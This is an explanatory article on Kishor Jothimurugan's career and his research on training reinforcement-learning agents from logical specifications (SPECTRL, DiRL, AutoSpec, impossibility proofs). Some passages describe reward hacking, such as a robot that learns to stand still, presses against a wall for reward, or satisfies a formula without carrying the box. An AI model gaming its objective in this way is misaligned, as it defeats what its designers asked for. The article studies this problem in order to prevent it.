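# Kishor Jothimurugan: his career and his research on formal specifications for reinforcement learning

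## Who is Kishor Jothimurugan, and what problem did he work on?

Kishor Jothimurugan is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting in an environment and receiving feedback. The feedback is usually a number, called the reward, and a person has to write the rule that produces it. Jothimurugan's research replaces that hand-written rule with a logical specification, a formula that is true of some runs of the system and false of others. For example, the formula might be true of every run in which a robot reaches its target without hitting anything. He received his PhD from the University of Pennsylvania in 2023 and has since worked at the investment firm Two Sigma.

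The approach comes from formal methods, the part of computer science in which researchers describe mathematically what a system should do and then try to prove that it does. A neural network that has learned to steer a robot by trial and error normally has no such description or proof. Most of Jothimurugan's papers are about writing the description and using it to train the system, and a few are also about proving that the trained system satisfies it.

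### Education and career

Jothimurugan received a B.S. with honours from the Chennai Mathematical Institute in India in 2017, according to the short biography in Alur, Bansal and colleagues' *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a proposal for a conference tutorial. His 2023 dissertation, a 2025 tutorial paper and a 2026 magazine article have the same title, so readers can often distinguish the four works only by date.

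Rajeev Alur, a specialist in formal methods, supervised Jothimurugan's dissertation at Penn. The other committee members were Sampath Kannan, George Pappas and Osbert Bastani from Penn, and Thomas Henzinger from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. In his acknowledgements, Jothimurugan thanks Alur for giving him the confidence to work between two fields "despite my background being primarily in formal methods". He also thanks three undergraduate mentors, B. Srivathsan, Madhavan Mukund and S. Praveen, who encouraged him to go into research.

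Jothimurugan did several industry internships as a student and thanks eight mentors from them. Three of the mentors, Lorenzo Maggi, Jeongran Lee and Matthew Andrews, also co-wrote a 2020 paper about shipping with him. The other five were Baishakhi Ray, Siddhartha Jain, Parminder Bhatia, Lee Pike and Andrew Gacek.

Alur's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists Jothimurugan among former students as "PhD Spring 2023, now at Two Sigma". Jothimurugan's website gives his job title as Quantitative Researcher. Both later tutorial publications include a note that the views expressed are the authors' and not necessarily the firm's.

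### Collaborators and papers

Three people appear repeatedly on his papers, including Alur and Bastani. Alur came to Penn from Bell Laboratories in 1997 and is known for timed automata, a mathematical model of systems that have to meet deadlines. In 2024 he won the Donald E. Knuth Prize, an award for work on the foundations of computer science, and that October he gave his prize lecture on specification-guided reinforcement learning. Bastani contributed expertise in machine learning. He leads a Penn research group on trustworthy machine learning, and Jothimurugan says he learned a lot about reinforcement learning from him.

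Suguman Bansal joined them later. She dates her postdoctoral fellowship at Penn, under Alur, from July 2020 to August 2022, and has been an assistant professor at Georgia Tech since January 2023. She too has a bachelor's degree from the Chennai Mathematical Institute. Jothimurugan thanks her for advice on talks, application statements and his CV, so she was something of a mentor as well as a co-author.

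The publications begin in 2019 with *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani presented at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It introduced SPECTRL, their language for specifying tasks. Three more papers followed in 2021. *Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, with the same two co-authors, appeared at the conference AISTATS. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, with Bansal as an additional co-author, appeared at NeurIPS and introduced DiRL, an algorithm that breaks a SPECTRL task into subtasks and learns them separately. *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers* appeared at EMSOFT, a conference on embedded software. Its first author was Radoslav Ivanov, then a postdoctoral researcher with Alur and Pappas, and two of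 Alur's master's students, Steve Hsu and Shaan Vaidya, also worked on it.

In 2022 Jothimurugan, Bansal, Bastani and Alur extended the approach to several agents in *Specification-Guided Learning of Nash Equilibria with High Social Welfare*, published at CAV, the leading conference on computer-aided verification. The same four set out their theory in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, which includes proofs that some kinds of guarantee are impossible. It appeared in a volume of essays for the sixtieth birthday of Henzinger, the outside member of Jothimurugan's committee.

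A second CAV paper, *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, followed in 2023, written with Alur, Bastani, Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi. Jothimurugan's publication list also includes *Robust Subtask Learning for Compositional Generalization*, written with Hsu, Bastani and Alur.

Two papers on the list are unrelated to logical specifications for RL. One of them, *Space-efficient Query Evaluation over Probabilistic Event Streams*, written with Alur, Yu Chen and Sanjeev Khanna, is about networks of connected devices that have to make decisions in real time. A program in such a network must answer queries about data as it arrives, using little memory. The paper covers streams whose events are probabilistic.

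The shipping paper, dated September 2020, is *Learning Algorithms for Regenerative Stopping Problems with Applications to Shipping Consolidation in Logistics*. In a regenerative stopping problem, a controller repeatedly decides whether to stop, and each stop returns the system to its starting condition. The aim is the lowest long-run average cost. A depot that holds parcels back to send them together faces this problem, because each dispatch sends out all the held parcels and the waiting begins again. The traditional method is to estimate the underlying process from data and then compute a strategy for the estimated model. The paper uses learning algorithms instead.

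### Tutorials

Much of what he has published since his dissertation is explanatory. At AAAI 2023, a general conference on artificial intelligence, he presented a tutorial with Alur, Bansal and Bastani. They planned for it to last an hour and three-quarters, with 40 minutes on practical algorithms and 35 on theory, and expected 50 to 100 people. They offered it because research on the subject was scattered. The foundations had appeared at formal-methods and AI conferences, and the algorithms and applications at machine-learning, robotics and cyber-physical-systems conferences, so few researchers would have come across all of it.

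Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues then published a written version, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in May 2025 at NeuS, a conference on systems that combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The February issue of *Communications of the ACM* (2026), the monthly magazine of the main professional society for computing, carried an article by the four of them. The magazine's contents page lists the authors alphabetically, with Alur first and Jothimurugan last, while Bansal's CV lists Jothimurugan first.

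### How reinforcement learning works

The tutorials use a warehouse robot as their running example. It has to carry boxes from one place to another without colliding with anything.

RL researchers model the warehouse as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a distribution η over starting states, and a transition function *T*, where *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. For the robot, a state can be a pair of coordinates on the warehouse floor, and an action can be a velocity. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

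A policy, written π, is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action. When the robot follows its policy, it produces a run, which is an alternating sequence of states and actions. Each transition involves chance, so the same policy can produce different runs, some more likely than others.

This is a learning problem because the agent does not know *T*. It has to learn it by trying actions, usually in a simulator with two operations. *Reset* puts the robot in a starting state, and *step* carries out an action and returns the resulting state. The simulator can also be the physical robot. Jothimurugan and colleagues illustrate this with an MDP of four states. An agent that keeps trying action *a*₁ in state *s*₀ lands in *s*₁ about half the time and in *s*₃ the rest, and it can estimate the probabilities from these results.

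The agent also needs a goal, and in ordinary RL the goal comes from a reward function *r*, which gives a number for each state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total. Over an endless run a plain total could grow without limit, so researchers usually multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is then

*J*(π) = E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + γ³*r*₃ + … ],

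where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and E stands for the average over all the runs the policy might produce. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later, about 0.35 after ten steps and almost nothing after a hundred. A discounting agent is in a hurry.

In the four-state example, suppose *s*₁ is the target and the reward is 1 for every step the agent spends there. If the policy takes *a*₁ at the start, the agent has an even chance of reaching *s*₁ after one step and staying there, which gives a discounted total reward of γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ). Otherwise the agent ends up in *s*₃ and earns nothing. So *J*(π) = γ/(2(1 − γ)), which is 4.5 for γ = 0.9. If the task has a fixed time limit of *H* steps, the agent can maximise the expected sum of the first *H* rewards instead.

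### The case against hand-written rewards

None of this helps the person who has to write *r*. They must decide whether to reward the warehouse robot for each move in the right direction or only once a box has arrived, and how many successful deliveries should offset one collision. The robot may learn never to move if most of the reward comes from staying clear of obstacles, or to take dangerous shortcuts if deliveries count for too much.

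The standing robot would be a simple case of reward hacking, which Jothimurugan describes as an agent learning to optimise its rewards without achieving the objective. The 2023 tutorial proposal cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, on this point. Reward hacking is one of several problems with rewards that Jothimurugan raises in his dissertation, and not the one he discusses at greatest length. When a task has many goals and constraints, the designer has to combine them all into a single number. Reward functions that describe the same task can also differ greatly in how quickly an agent learns from them, and with some it may not learn at all.

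Another difficulty is that some tasks require memory. Suppose a robot has to go along a corridor from *s* to *t* and back to *s*. A step towards *t* should be rewarded on the way out but not on the way back, even when the robot is at the same position. A reward that depends only on the current state and action would be the same on both trips if the state recorded only position. The designer has to add variables to the state that record which parts of the job are done, and a longer job needs more of them.

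Jothimurugan and colleagues argue that these difficulties all arise because writing a reward function combines two different problems: task specification, which is about what the agent should accomplish, and reward shaping, which is about what feedback will help it learn. Even on an easy task, a reward that serves one purpose may not serve the other. Suppose the robot must reach a region *B*. A reward of 1 on arrival and 0 before that specifies the task exactly, but a robot moving at random may take a very long time to receive any reward. A reward that rises as the robot gets closer to *B* gives feedback at every step, but it also changes the objective. If there is a wall between the robot and *B*, the robot can collect more reward for a while by pressing against the wall than by going around it.

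### What a logical specification looks like

Jothimurugan and his co-authors propose that the designer should write down only the task. The best-known notation for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about programs. LTL starts from simple statements that are true or false in any given state, such as *g*, "the robot is at the target", and *o*, "the robot is at an obstacle". It joins them with the usual *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *not* (¬), and adds operators for time. The warehouse task becomes

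Eventually *g* ∧ Always ¬*o*,

or in words: at some point reach the target, and at every point avoid the obstacles. The operators also combine. "Always Eventually *a*" is true of a run that keeps coming back to area *a* for ever, which is how one would write a patrol.

A run scores 1 if it satisfies the formula φ and 0 otherwise. The robot that stands still all day scores 0 because it never reaches *g*. One that clips a shelf in its third step scores 0 whatever it does afterwards. A slow, careful delivery scores the same as a fast one. The value of a policy is the average of these scores, which is the probability that a run satisfies φ, and the learning problem is to find the policy that maximizes this probability. In the four-state example, the policy that takes *a*₁ satisfies "Eventually *s*₁" with probability 0.5. That number is much easier to interpret than 4.5 because it does not depend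 on the choice of γ.

Separating the two problems helps whoever has to describe the task. The there-and-back example shows this well, since a specification can state in one line what a reward on the current state and action cannot express. Most of these methods, including Jothimurugan's own, still use rewards, but a program derives them from the formula and an ordinary RL algorithm then learns from them. Somebody still has to solve the shaping problem, but they can solve it once for a whole specification language, so the designer of each new task doesn't have to.

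The formula can also be wrong. "Eventually *g* ∧ Always ¬*o*" covers the robot's position but not the box, so a robot that arrives empty-handed satisfies it. *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a magazine article by Alur, Bansal and colleagues, describes a fuller version in four steps: go to the object, pick it up, go to the target, and put it down, avoiding obstacles on both trips. The article also names as a main caveat that the user has to provide an appropriate specification. An agent can exploit a gap in a formula much as it exploits a gap in a reward function. The hope is that people will find the gap more easily in a short line of logic than in a page of weights and bonuses. That seems plausible, but the learning curves in the dissertation don't test it, because they plot how often a policy completes the task against how much experience it needed.

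The same authors concede that the method offers little when a task has little or no logical structure. If the robot only has to reach one place and the only difficulty is manoeuvring, a reward function describes the task about as well.

### What the dissertation set out to fix

Other researchers were already training agents from formulas when Jothimurugan started, and much of his dissertation responds to weaknesses he saw in their methods. Those methods mostly generated sparse rewards, so the agent received nothing until it had finished the whole task or failed. Most also trained one neural network for the entire task, even when the task could be divided into parts using the formula, and the experience they needed grew rapidly as specifications got longer. The kinds of theoretical guarantee also differed between papers, and there was no common framework for comparing them.

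Jothimurugan's last complaint was that researchers could verify the safety of a neural network controller only over short periods. Over a long task, the approximations in their calculations accumulated until the method failed. He wrote that this made RL impractical for safety-critical systems.

He typically writes about safety this way. Alur and colleagues begin the 2023 tutorial proposal with the spread of machine learning and the attention it has drawn to "building trustworthy AI". They hope to advance that goal by combining learning with logical reasoning, and they list people who work on safe AI among those who would benefit most from the tutorial. The safety problems Jothimurugan and his co-authors work on are concrete ones about machines that move: whether a car stays on its track, or whether a robot keeps out of the regions its specification forbids.

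## How can a written task specification train a robot controller?

For a task with a fixed time limit, a formula's score of 1 or 0 for each run can serve directly as the reward. Jothimurugan and his co-authors point out in their 2025 tutorial that the policy with the highest expected reward is then also the one most likely to complete the task. This approach doesn't work for tasks without a time limit. Even with a time limit, the reward is sparse, so most of the effort goes into turning the formula into earlier and more frequent feedback.

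### The SPECTRL language

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, the paper they had presented at NeurIPS in 2019, start from a deliberately small language. Its basic unit is the predicate, a test that is true or false in any single state. For example, "reach *x*" is true when the robot is within one unit of *x* in every coordinate, and "avoid *O*" is true when it is outside the region *O*. The user can write any such test as a piece of code and join tests with *and* and *or*. Four constructs then turn predicates into tasks:

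- **achieve *b***: at some point the run reaches a state where *b* is true.
- **φ ensuring *b***: the run completes φ, and *b* is true in every state along the way.
- **φ₁; φ₂**: the run splits into two parts, the first of which completes φ₁ and the second φ₂.
- **φ₁ or φ₂**: the run completes at least one of the two.

"Achieve" and "ensuring" correspond to Eventually and Always in LTL. One of the paper's examples is a quadcopter that has to fly to *q*, take a photograph and return to its owner at *p*, without hitting the building *O* or running out of power:

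achieve (reach *q*; reach *p*) ensuring (avoid *O* ∧ fuel > 0).

The placement of brackets determines which parts of the task an "ensuring" clause covers. If the designer attaches the clause to the first leg only, a quadcopter that flies through the building on its way home still satisfies the formula.

SPECTRL cannot express an endless patrol, because a run must complete any SPECTRL task in finite time. This restriction keeps the formulas simple enough for a program to turn into useful rewards.

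### From formula to reward

The program works like a compiler and begins by replacing true and false with degrees. The degree of "reach *x*" is 1 minus the distance to *x*, and the degree of "avoid *O*" is the distance to *O*, so each is positive exactly when the predicate is true. The program takes the smaller of two degrees for *and* and the larger for *or*. Over a whole run, "achieve *b*" gets the highest degree that *b* had at any moment, while "ensuring *b*" caps the total at the lowest. In an example with invented numbers, the quadcopter passes 0.3 from *q* and 0.4 from *p*, never comes closer than 0.5 to the building and lands with 2 units of fuel. The four degrees are 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 2, and the run's score is the smallest of them, 0.5.

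Earlier researchers used this score directly as the reward. But the quadcopter's task, like the there-and-back trip along the corridor, requires the controller to remember what it has already done, and its position and fuel don't show that.

SPECTRL therefore adds a task monitor, a small automaton that runs alongside the robot and records its progress. The quadcopter's monitor has four states and four numeric registers. It starts in a state that means "*q* not yet reached". Once the quadcopter is near *q*, the monitor can move to its second state and store how closely the quadcopter reached *q*. It can move to the third state only if the fuel, the distance from the building and the stored value have all been positive so far. The fourth state means that the quadcopter has reached *p*, and a second register stores how closely. The other two registers hold the smallest distance from the building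 and the lowest fuel level so far. The reward in the final state is the smallest value in the four registers.

The agent observes the monitor's state and registers along with its ordinary observations, which gives it the memory it lacked. It also chooses when the monitor changes state, so every action has two parts, a velocity and a monitor transition. For example, a quadcopter at the edge of the region around *q* could record a degree of 0.1 at once, or fly closer and record 0.9 a few steps later. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that a run satisfies the specification exactly when some choice of transitions earns a positive reward.

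A run that never reaches the final monitor state would still score minus infinity, so the compiler gives partial credit. The reward for an unfinished run is

α + 2*C*(*d* − *D*) + *L*.

Here α measures how close the run came to the next monitor transition, and *C* is a bound on the size of α. The depth of the monitor state where the run ended is *d* (the length of the longest path to it from the start), *D* is the greatest depth in the monitor, and *L* is a number below the reward of any finished run. Each extra level of depth adds at least 2*C* to the reward, which is the most α can vary. A quadcopter that has completed *q* therefore never scores less than one that has not, however close the second one came, and a finished run scores higher than every unfinished one.

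This formula preserves the ranking of individual runs. If each action has only one possible outcome, it also preserves the best policy. When outcomes depend on chance, a policy's value is its average reward over many runs, and the formula can change how those averages rank. For example, a policy that finishes the task half the time and otherwise never leaves the first stage may average less than one that always stalls just before the end. For environments with chance, the argument for the shaped reward is that it worked in the paper's experiments.

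### The 2019 experiments

The main test used a simulated robot moving in two dimensions. It started at (5, 0) with 7 units of fuel and had 40 steps, and a square obstacle stood between it and a target at (5, 10). The robot burned fuel faster the further it was from the vertical axis, so going around the left of the obstacle used less fuel than going around the right. There were seven specifications. The simplest required the robot to reach (5, 10) without touching the obstacle. The second added the fuel limit, the third a return to the start, and the fourth a choice between two intermediate targets. The last three were sequences of three, four and five targets.

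They trained a separate small neural network for each monitor state using augmented random search, which tries random changes to a network's weights and follows the ones that raise the reward. They compared SPECTRL with a version that lacked the partial credit and with two earlier methods. TLTL, by Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta, uses the degree of satisfaction as the reward and has no monitor. The constrained cross-entropy method (CCE), by Min Wen and Ufuk Topcu, lets the user state an objective and safety constraints separately.

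SPECTRL came close to 100% success in all five training runs on the first five specifications, and in four of the five runs on the last two. CCE did worse when the fuel limit was added to the obstacle. TLTL did about as well as SPECTRL on the first, third and fourth specifications, at least in some runs, though it learned the first and fourth more slowly. Both methods did poorly on the sequences of three or more targets, where the right move at (5, 0) depends on whether the robot has already been to (5, 10). The there-and-back task probably avoided this problem because a robot can go up one side of the obstacle and down the other, and is finished when it gets back to (5, 0). Partial credit mattered most on the long sequences, since without it the search makes no progress until it happens to find a policy that finishes the whole task.

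The learning curves look better than the full set of runs. Jothimurugan writes in the dissertation that the plots omit the best and worst of the five runs to exclude outliers, and average the other three. On the two longest tasks, the omitted worst run is presumably the one that failed. The 2019 paper's introduction also claims a success rate of at least 97% on every task, which can't be true of all five runs. One failure in five is fairly high for a task with four or five targets, but the advantage over the two older methods on those tasks is still large.

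Another experiment used cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The cart had to move right to position 0.5 and return to 0 while keeping the pole within 12 degrees of vertical. SPECTRL learned the task, TLTL learned it more slowly, and CCE did not learn it. The learning curve is an average of three runs.

### Where a single reward breaks down

SPECTRL's weakness appears in a building with nine rooms in a three-by-three grid. The robot starts in the bottom-left room and must visit either the top-left or the bottom-right room, then go to the top-right room, while avoiding an obstacle on the way to the top-left room. Walls block the direct path from the bottom-right room to the top-right room.

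The shaped reward is the same for reaching either intermediate room, and the bottom-right one is easier to reach because no obstacle is in the way. A learner that chooses this room can't go straight from there to the goal. To improve, it would have to give up a subgoal it reaches reliably and practise a harder one that brings no more reward at first. The reward contains no information about what lies beyond the first subgoal. Longer tasks involve more such choices, and SPECTRL treats them all as part of one learning problem.

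*Abstract Value Iteration for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (AISTATS 2021) was a step towards separating them. Its algorithm, R-AVI, plans over regions of the state space and uses ordinary RL to learn how to move between them. A person still has to define the task with a reward function and supply the regions, which cannot overlap. R-AVI also trains every movement policy several times, because its assumptions about where the robot will start change with each round of planning.

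### How DiRL plans and learns

Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues derive the regions from the formula in *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021). Their algorithm, DiRL, turns a SPECTRL specification into an abstract graph whose points are regions of states and whose links, or edges, are subtasks. "Achieve *b*" gives two points, "anywhere" and "where *b* is true", with one edge between them. "Ensuring *b*" doesn't change the graph's shape but restricts which runs count as safe on each edge. A semicolon joins the end of one graph to the first subtasks of the next, and "or" merges the starting points of two graphs. The graph has at most one more point than the formula has constructs. A run satisfies the formula exactly when it safely follows some path through the graph. The graph for the nine-room task has four points and four edges.

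The formula does not contain the walls, so the graph has an edge from the bottom-right room to the top-right even though the robot can't use it. DiRL finds this out by training. It learns a policy for an edge, runs the policy many times and estimates the probability *P* that it succeeds. The edge then gets the cost −log *P*. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the path with the lowest total cost is the one with the highest product of success probabilities. Here is the nine-room graph with invented probabilities:

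| Subtask | *P* (invented) | Cost, −ln *P* |
|---|---|---|
| Start to top-left | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Start to bottom-right | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Top-left to top-right | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Bottom-right to top-right | 0.05 | 3.00 |

DiRL searches like Dijkstra's algorithm, the classic method for finding the shortest route on a map, which always continues from the nearest unexplored point. It first trains the two policies that leave the start and finds that the bottom-right room is nearer, at 0.05. From there it trains a policy for reaching the top-right room, but that policy nearly always fails, which brings the total distance to 3.05. The nearest remaining point is now the top-left room, at 0.22, so DiRL trains the policy from there and reaches the goal at a total distance of 0.33. No nearer point is left, so it returns the route through the top-left room. That route's success probability is 0.80 × 0.90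 = 0.72, while the other route's is less than 0.05.

If the bottom-right room had led to the goal with probability 0.90, that route would have had a total cost of 0.16. DiRL would then have stopped before training anything from the top-left room, because just reaching that room has a cost of 0.22.

The order of training also matters because how well a policy does from the top-left room depends on where in the room the robot starts, which depends on the policy that brought it there. If the robot always comes in along the lower wall, a policy trained from the middle of the room may fail. DiRL therefore runs the policies it has already learned, records the states where the robot ends up, and trains the next policy from those states. In the final controller, the robot then starts each subtask from the same mix of states as in training, and DiRL never has to train an edge twice.

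This is also why the probabilities can be multiplied. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the finished controller's probability of satisfying the specification is at least the product of the success probabilities along its path. The true probability can be higher, because a robot may miss its intended route and still complete the task in another way that the specification allows. In practice DiRL estimates each probability from a sample, so the computed bound has some sampling error.

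The theorem does not guarantee that the controller is optimal. Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best path when edge weights are fixed, but here the weight of an edge leaving a room depends on how the robot entered the room. The lowest-weight way in may leave the robot in an awkward corner, and DiRL would not go back and try a higher-weight one. DiRL also commits to one sequence of regions, whereas an optimal controller might take different routes from the left and right halves of a room. RL may also fail to find a good policy for some edge.

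DiRL also requires a simulator that can restart from any state the robot has visited before. This is usually possible in software but not with a physical robot. Jothimurugan and his coauthors suggest instead running the learned policies from the beginning each time to bring the robot to the right region, and trying again whenever it fails to get there.

### How well DiRL worked

Jothimurugan and his coauthors tested DiRL on the nine rooms, a building of sixteen rooms and a simulated robot arm. They compared it with SPECTRL, TLTL, R-AVI and two methods built on reward machines, QRM and HRM. With a reward machine, the user writes the automaton and its rewards by hand. To make the comparison fair, they gave the methods that learn the whole task at once longer episodes, roughly in proportion to the number of subtasks on the longest path.

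In the nine-room building, most methods could handle a simple choice of room or a single obstacle. When the task included the misleading choice between the two corners, all the older methods failed except R-AVI, which solved the version without an obstacle.

The five sixteen-room tasks were progressively longer. Each full segment required the robot to reach the diagonally opposite room by way of one of the two other corners, and the longest task had four segments, for a graph of 16 edges. None of the older methods succeeded on tasks longer than one segment. DiRL learned good policies for all five tasks, and did so again with some of the doors blocked. These results are averages over ten runs. A four-segment route has eight subtasks in a row, so an overall success rate of 80% requires about 97% on each.

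The experience DiRL needed grew roughly in line with the number of edges. For tasks with 2 to 16 edges, it took an average of up to about 3 million simulation steps to reach success rates of 40%, 60% and 80%. The learning curve for the longest task extends to about 20 million steps. The paper plots final success rates as curves, without a table of exact percentages, and describes the policies as "high-quality". Its step counts cover training the edge policies. A robot that can't restart mid-task would need additional steps to travel to each starting region.

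The robot arm, a standard simulation called Fetch, has 25 numbers in its state and four in each action. Its basic task was a sequence of four predicates: the open gripper is just above the block, the gripper holds the block, the block is off the table, and the block is at the goal. A second version fixed the goal's position. The hardest version added a choice between two pairs of destinations, with each pair to be visited in order. DiRL learned all three tasks, while the other methods were ineffective. The learning curves, averaged over five runs, extend to about 140,000 steps for the basic task and 350,000 for the one with a choice.

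The evidence for splitting up tasks is strong within this range, since DiRL's lead over the other methods grew as the tasks got longer. But the authors chose tasks that divide neatly, and for the arm they also chose very helpful subgoals. "The block is at the goal" would have been a correct specification by itself, but it would have given DiRL only a single edge and no help discovering that the arm must grasp the block first.

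### When the specification is too coarse

A specification can therefore be correct and still be too coarse to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, address this with AutoSpec, a program that runs on top of DiRL or a similar algorithm. When the success rate of an edge's policy is below the user's threshold, AutoSpec collects runs of that policy and tries four kinds of change to the graph in a fixed order. It retrains the edge after each change and keeps the first one that raises the success rate above the threshold.

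The authors built a nine-room problem for each kind. SeqRefine can change either the target or the forbidden area, so they tested it twice:

| Refinement | Change to the specification | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqRefine, target | Removes parts of the target region that no run reached | 15% | 85% |
| SeqRefine, safety | Forbids the area where earlier runs failed | 30% | 75% |
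| AddRefine | Adds a waypoint at the midpoints of successful runs | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Keeps only the starting states that tend to lead to success | 40% | 80% |

The remaining refinement, OrRefine, sends the robot through another region already in the graph. In its test, the direct route never worked, and the detour made the task possible. Each test problem contains the fault that its refinement repairs, so the figures don't measure how often such faults occur. Part of PastRefine's gain may also come from no longer counting the hard starting states.

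A building of 100 rooms, with doors and target regions placed at random, is a better test. DiRL alone succeeded there about 20% of the time. Adding AutoSpec raised the rate to about 60% according to the paper's main text, or about 50% according to its appendix. The average computing time rose from about 240 seconds to 390 because AutoSpec had to train four to seven additional edges. Both reported rates are more than double DiRL's, but even at 60% the robot fails too often to be ready for use.

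Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, so AutoSpec can't make a task easier by dropping a requirement. But it can't detect a requirement missing from the original. If the designer of the warehouse task forgot to mention the box, the refined formula may well leave it out too. The authors also show that no method of this kind can always find a workable refinement when one exists.

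AutoSpec did not help at all when combined with LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its training over all the edges at once. On a fixed 100-room task where AutoSpec had raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60%, LSTS never completed several of the later subtasks. AutoSpec bases its changes largely on successful runs, and it had none for those subtasks.

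## What can learning from specifications not guarantee?

In practice, SPECTRL and DiRL both work with a time limit. Without one, even a specification as simple as "eventually reach the goal" causes problems that better training cannot remove. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Alur and their co-authors examine when the policy that earns the most reward is also the one most likely to satisfy the formula, and whether any algorithm is guaranteed to find it. Their answers are mostly negative. A chapter of Jothimurugan's dissertation covers the same theory.

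### Why discounted rewards can favour the wrong policy

The tutorials' four-state MDP shows the problem. Action *a*₁ reaches the target *s*₁ only half the time. Action *a*₂ leads to a waiting state, *s*₂, from which the agent moves to the target with probability ε at each step. Because the agent can wait as long as necessary, *a*₂ eventually reaches the target with probability 1. It is therefore twice as likely as *a*₁ to satisfy the specification "Eventually *s*₁".

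If the agent instead gets a reward of 1 for every step at the target, *a*₁ has its earlier value of γ/(2(1 − γ)), or 4.5 for γ = 0.9, while *a*₂ is worth

*J*(*a*₂) = εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is only about 0.74, so the agent learns to take the action that fails half the time. From the two formulas, *a*₁ earns more whenever ε is below (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 for γ = 0.9. If γ is 0.5 or less, *a*₁ earns more for every ε below 1.

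If ε = 0.01, the designer could get the right answer by raising γ above about 0.9901. But the agent doesn't know ε when it starts, and for every γ there is a slower environment in which the reward again favours *a*₁.

Changing the reward doesn't help either. Jothimurugan proves this by supposing that some reward, with some γ, ranked the two actions correctly whatever the transition probabilities were. In an environment where *a*₁ always reaches the target and an agent in *s*₂ never leaves, the run through *a*₁ must then earn more than the run that stays in *s*₂, by some margin. Because of discounting, everything after a certain step *t* is worth less than half that margin. Jothimurugan then changes the environment slightly, so that the agent has a tiny chance of leaving *s*₂ at each step and *a*₁ very occasionally fails. The agent still almost always spends the first *t* steps in *s*₂, so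 *a*₁ still earns more, even though only *a*₂ is now certain to reach the target eventually.

The proof covers rewards that depend on the agent's entire history, and a small modification gives the same result for "always stay safe".

### Changing the environment as well as the reward

A plain translation replaces the formula with a reward and keeps the same MDP. Alur and colleagues also define a broader operation, the sampling-based reduction, which can replace the MDP too. The agent must be able to simulate the new MDP using only the simulator of the old one, because the transition probabilities are unknown. Each new state therefore contains an old state plus extra information. Each step in the new MDP either changes only the extra information, with probabilities fixed in advance, or takes one action in the old MDP and updates the extra information according to the result. The reduction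 also includes a rule for turning a policy for the new MDP into one for the old.

This lets a designer add memory, add actions or end runs at random. Random endings can, for example, stand in for a lower discount factor. Suppose most states have a discount factor of 0.99 but one has 0.9. A reduction can use 0.99 everywhere, end the run with probability about 0.09 each time the agent acts in that one state, and scale up that state's rewards to compensate.

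Several published methods fit this definition, with one limitation. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) combines the MDP with an automaton for the formula, uses different discount factors in different states, and proves that maximizing the resulting reward maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula. As Jothimurugan points out, this holds only if the discount factors are close enough to 1, and how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities. The four-state example has the same problem with ε. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) calls the targets of such methods "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives, because they match the formula exactly only in a limit that no actual parameter setting reaches.

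### Why no algorithm can have a PAC guarantee

An algorithm might still learn from the formula in some other way. Learning algorithms are usually judged by whether they have a PAC guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance and a failure probability, and the algorithm must meet them within a fixed amount of experience. That amount can be enormous and can depend on the number of states and actions and the length of the formula, but not on the transition probabilities. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

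Learning guarantees exist for discounted rewards because an agent whose estimates of the probabilities are slightly wrong loses only a little reward. In *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) showed that LTL lacks this robustness and called it "simply too unforgiving" for learning. In their example, an agent must stay in a good state for ever and can choose between two actions. If the first keeps it there with probability 1 at each step and the second with probability 0.999999, the first never fails and the second is certain to fail eventually. If the two numbers are swapped, the right choice is reversed, although no probability has changed by more than a millionth.

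Jothimurugan's impossibility proof uses a similar pair of environments, which can be pictured as rooms. A robot starts in a hall. It can stay there or move permanently to a side room, and it must never fall into the pit below. In the safe-hall environment, the hall floor always holds, but the side room's floor gives way with probability δ at each step. In the safe-room environment, the two floors are swapped.

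No policy does well in both environments. In the safe-hall environment, the side room's floor is certain to give way eventually, so a policy that comes within, say, 0.1 of the best possible result must keep the robot in the hall for ever with probability at least 0.9. In the safe-room environment, the same policy makes the robot fall with probability at least 0.9. The proof uses the probability that the policy stays in the hall at each step, so it also covers policies that act at random or use their whole history. The result holds for any tolerance below 0.5.

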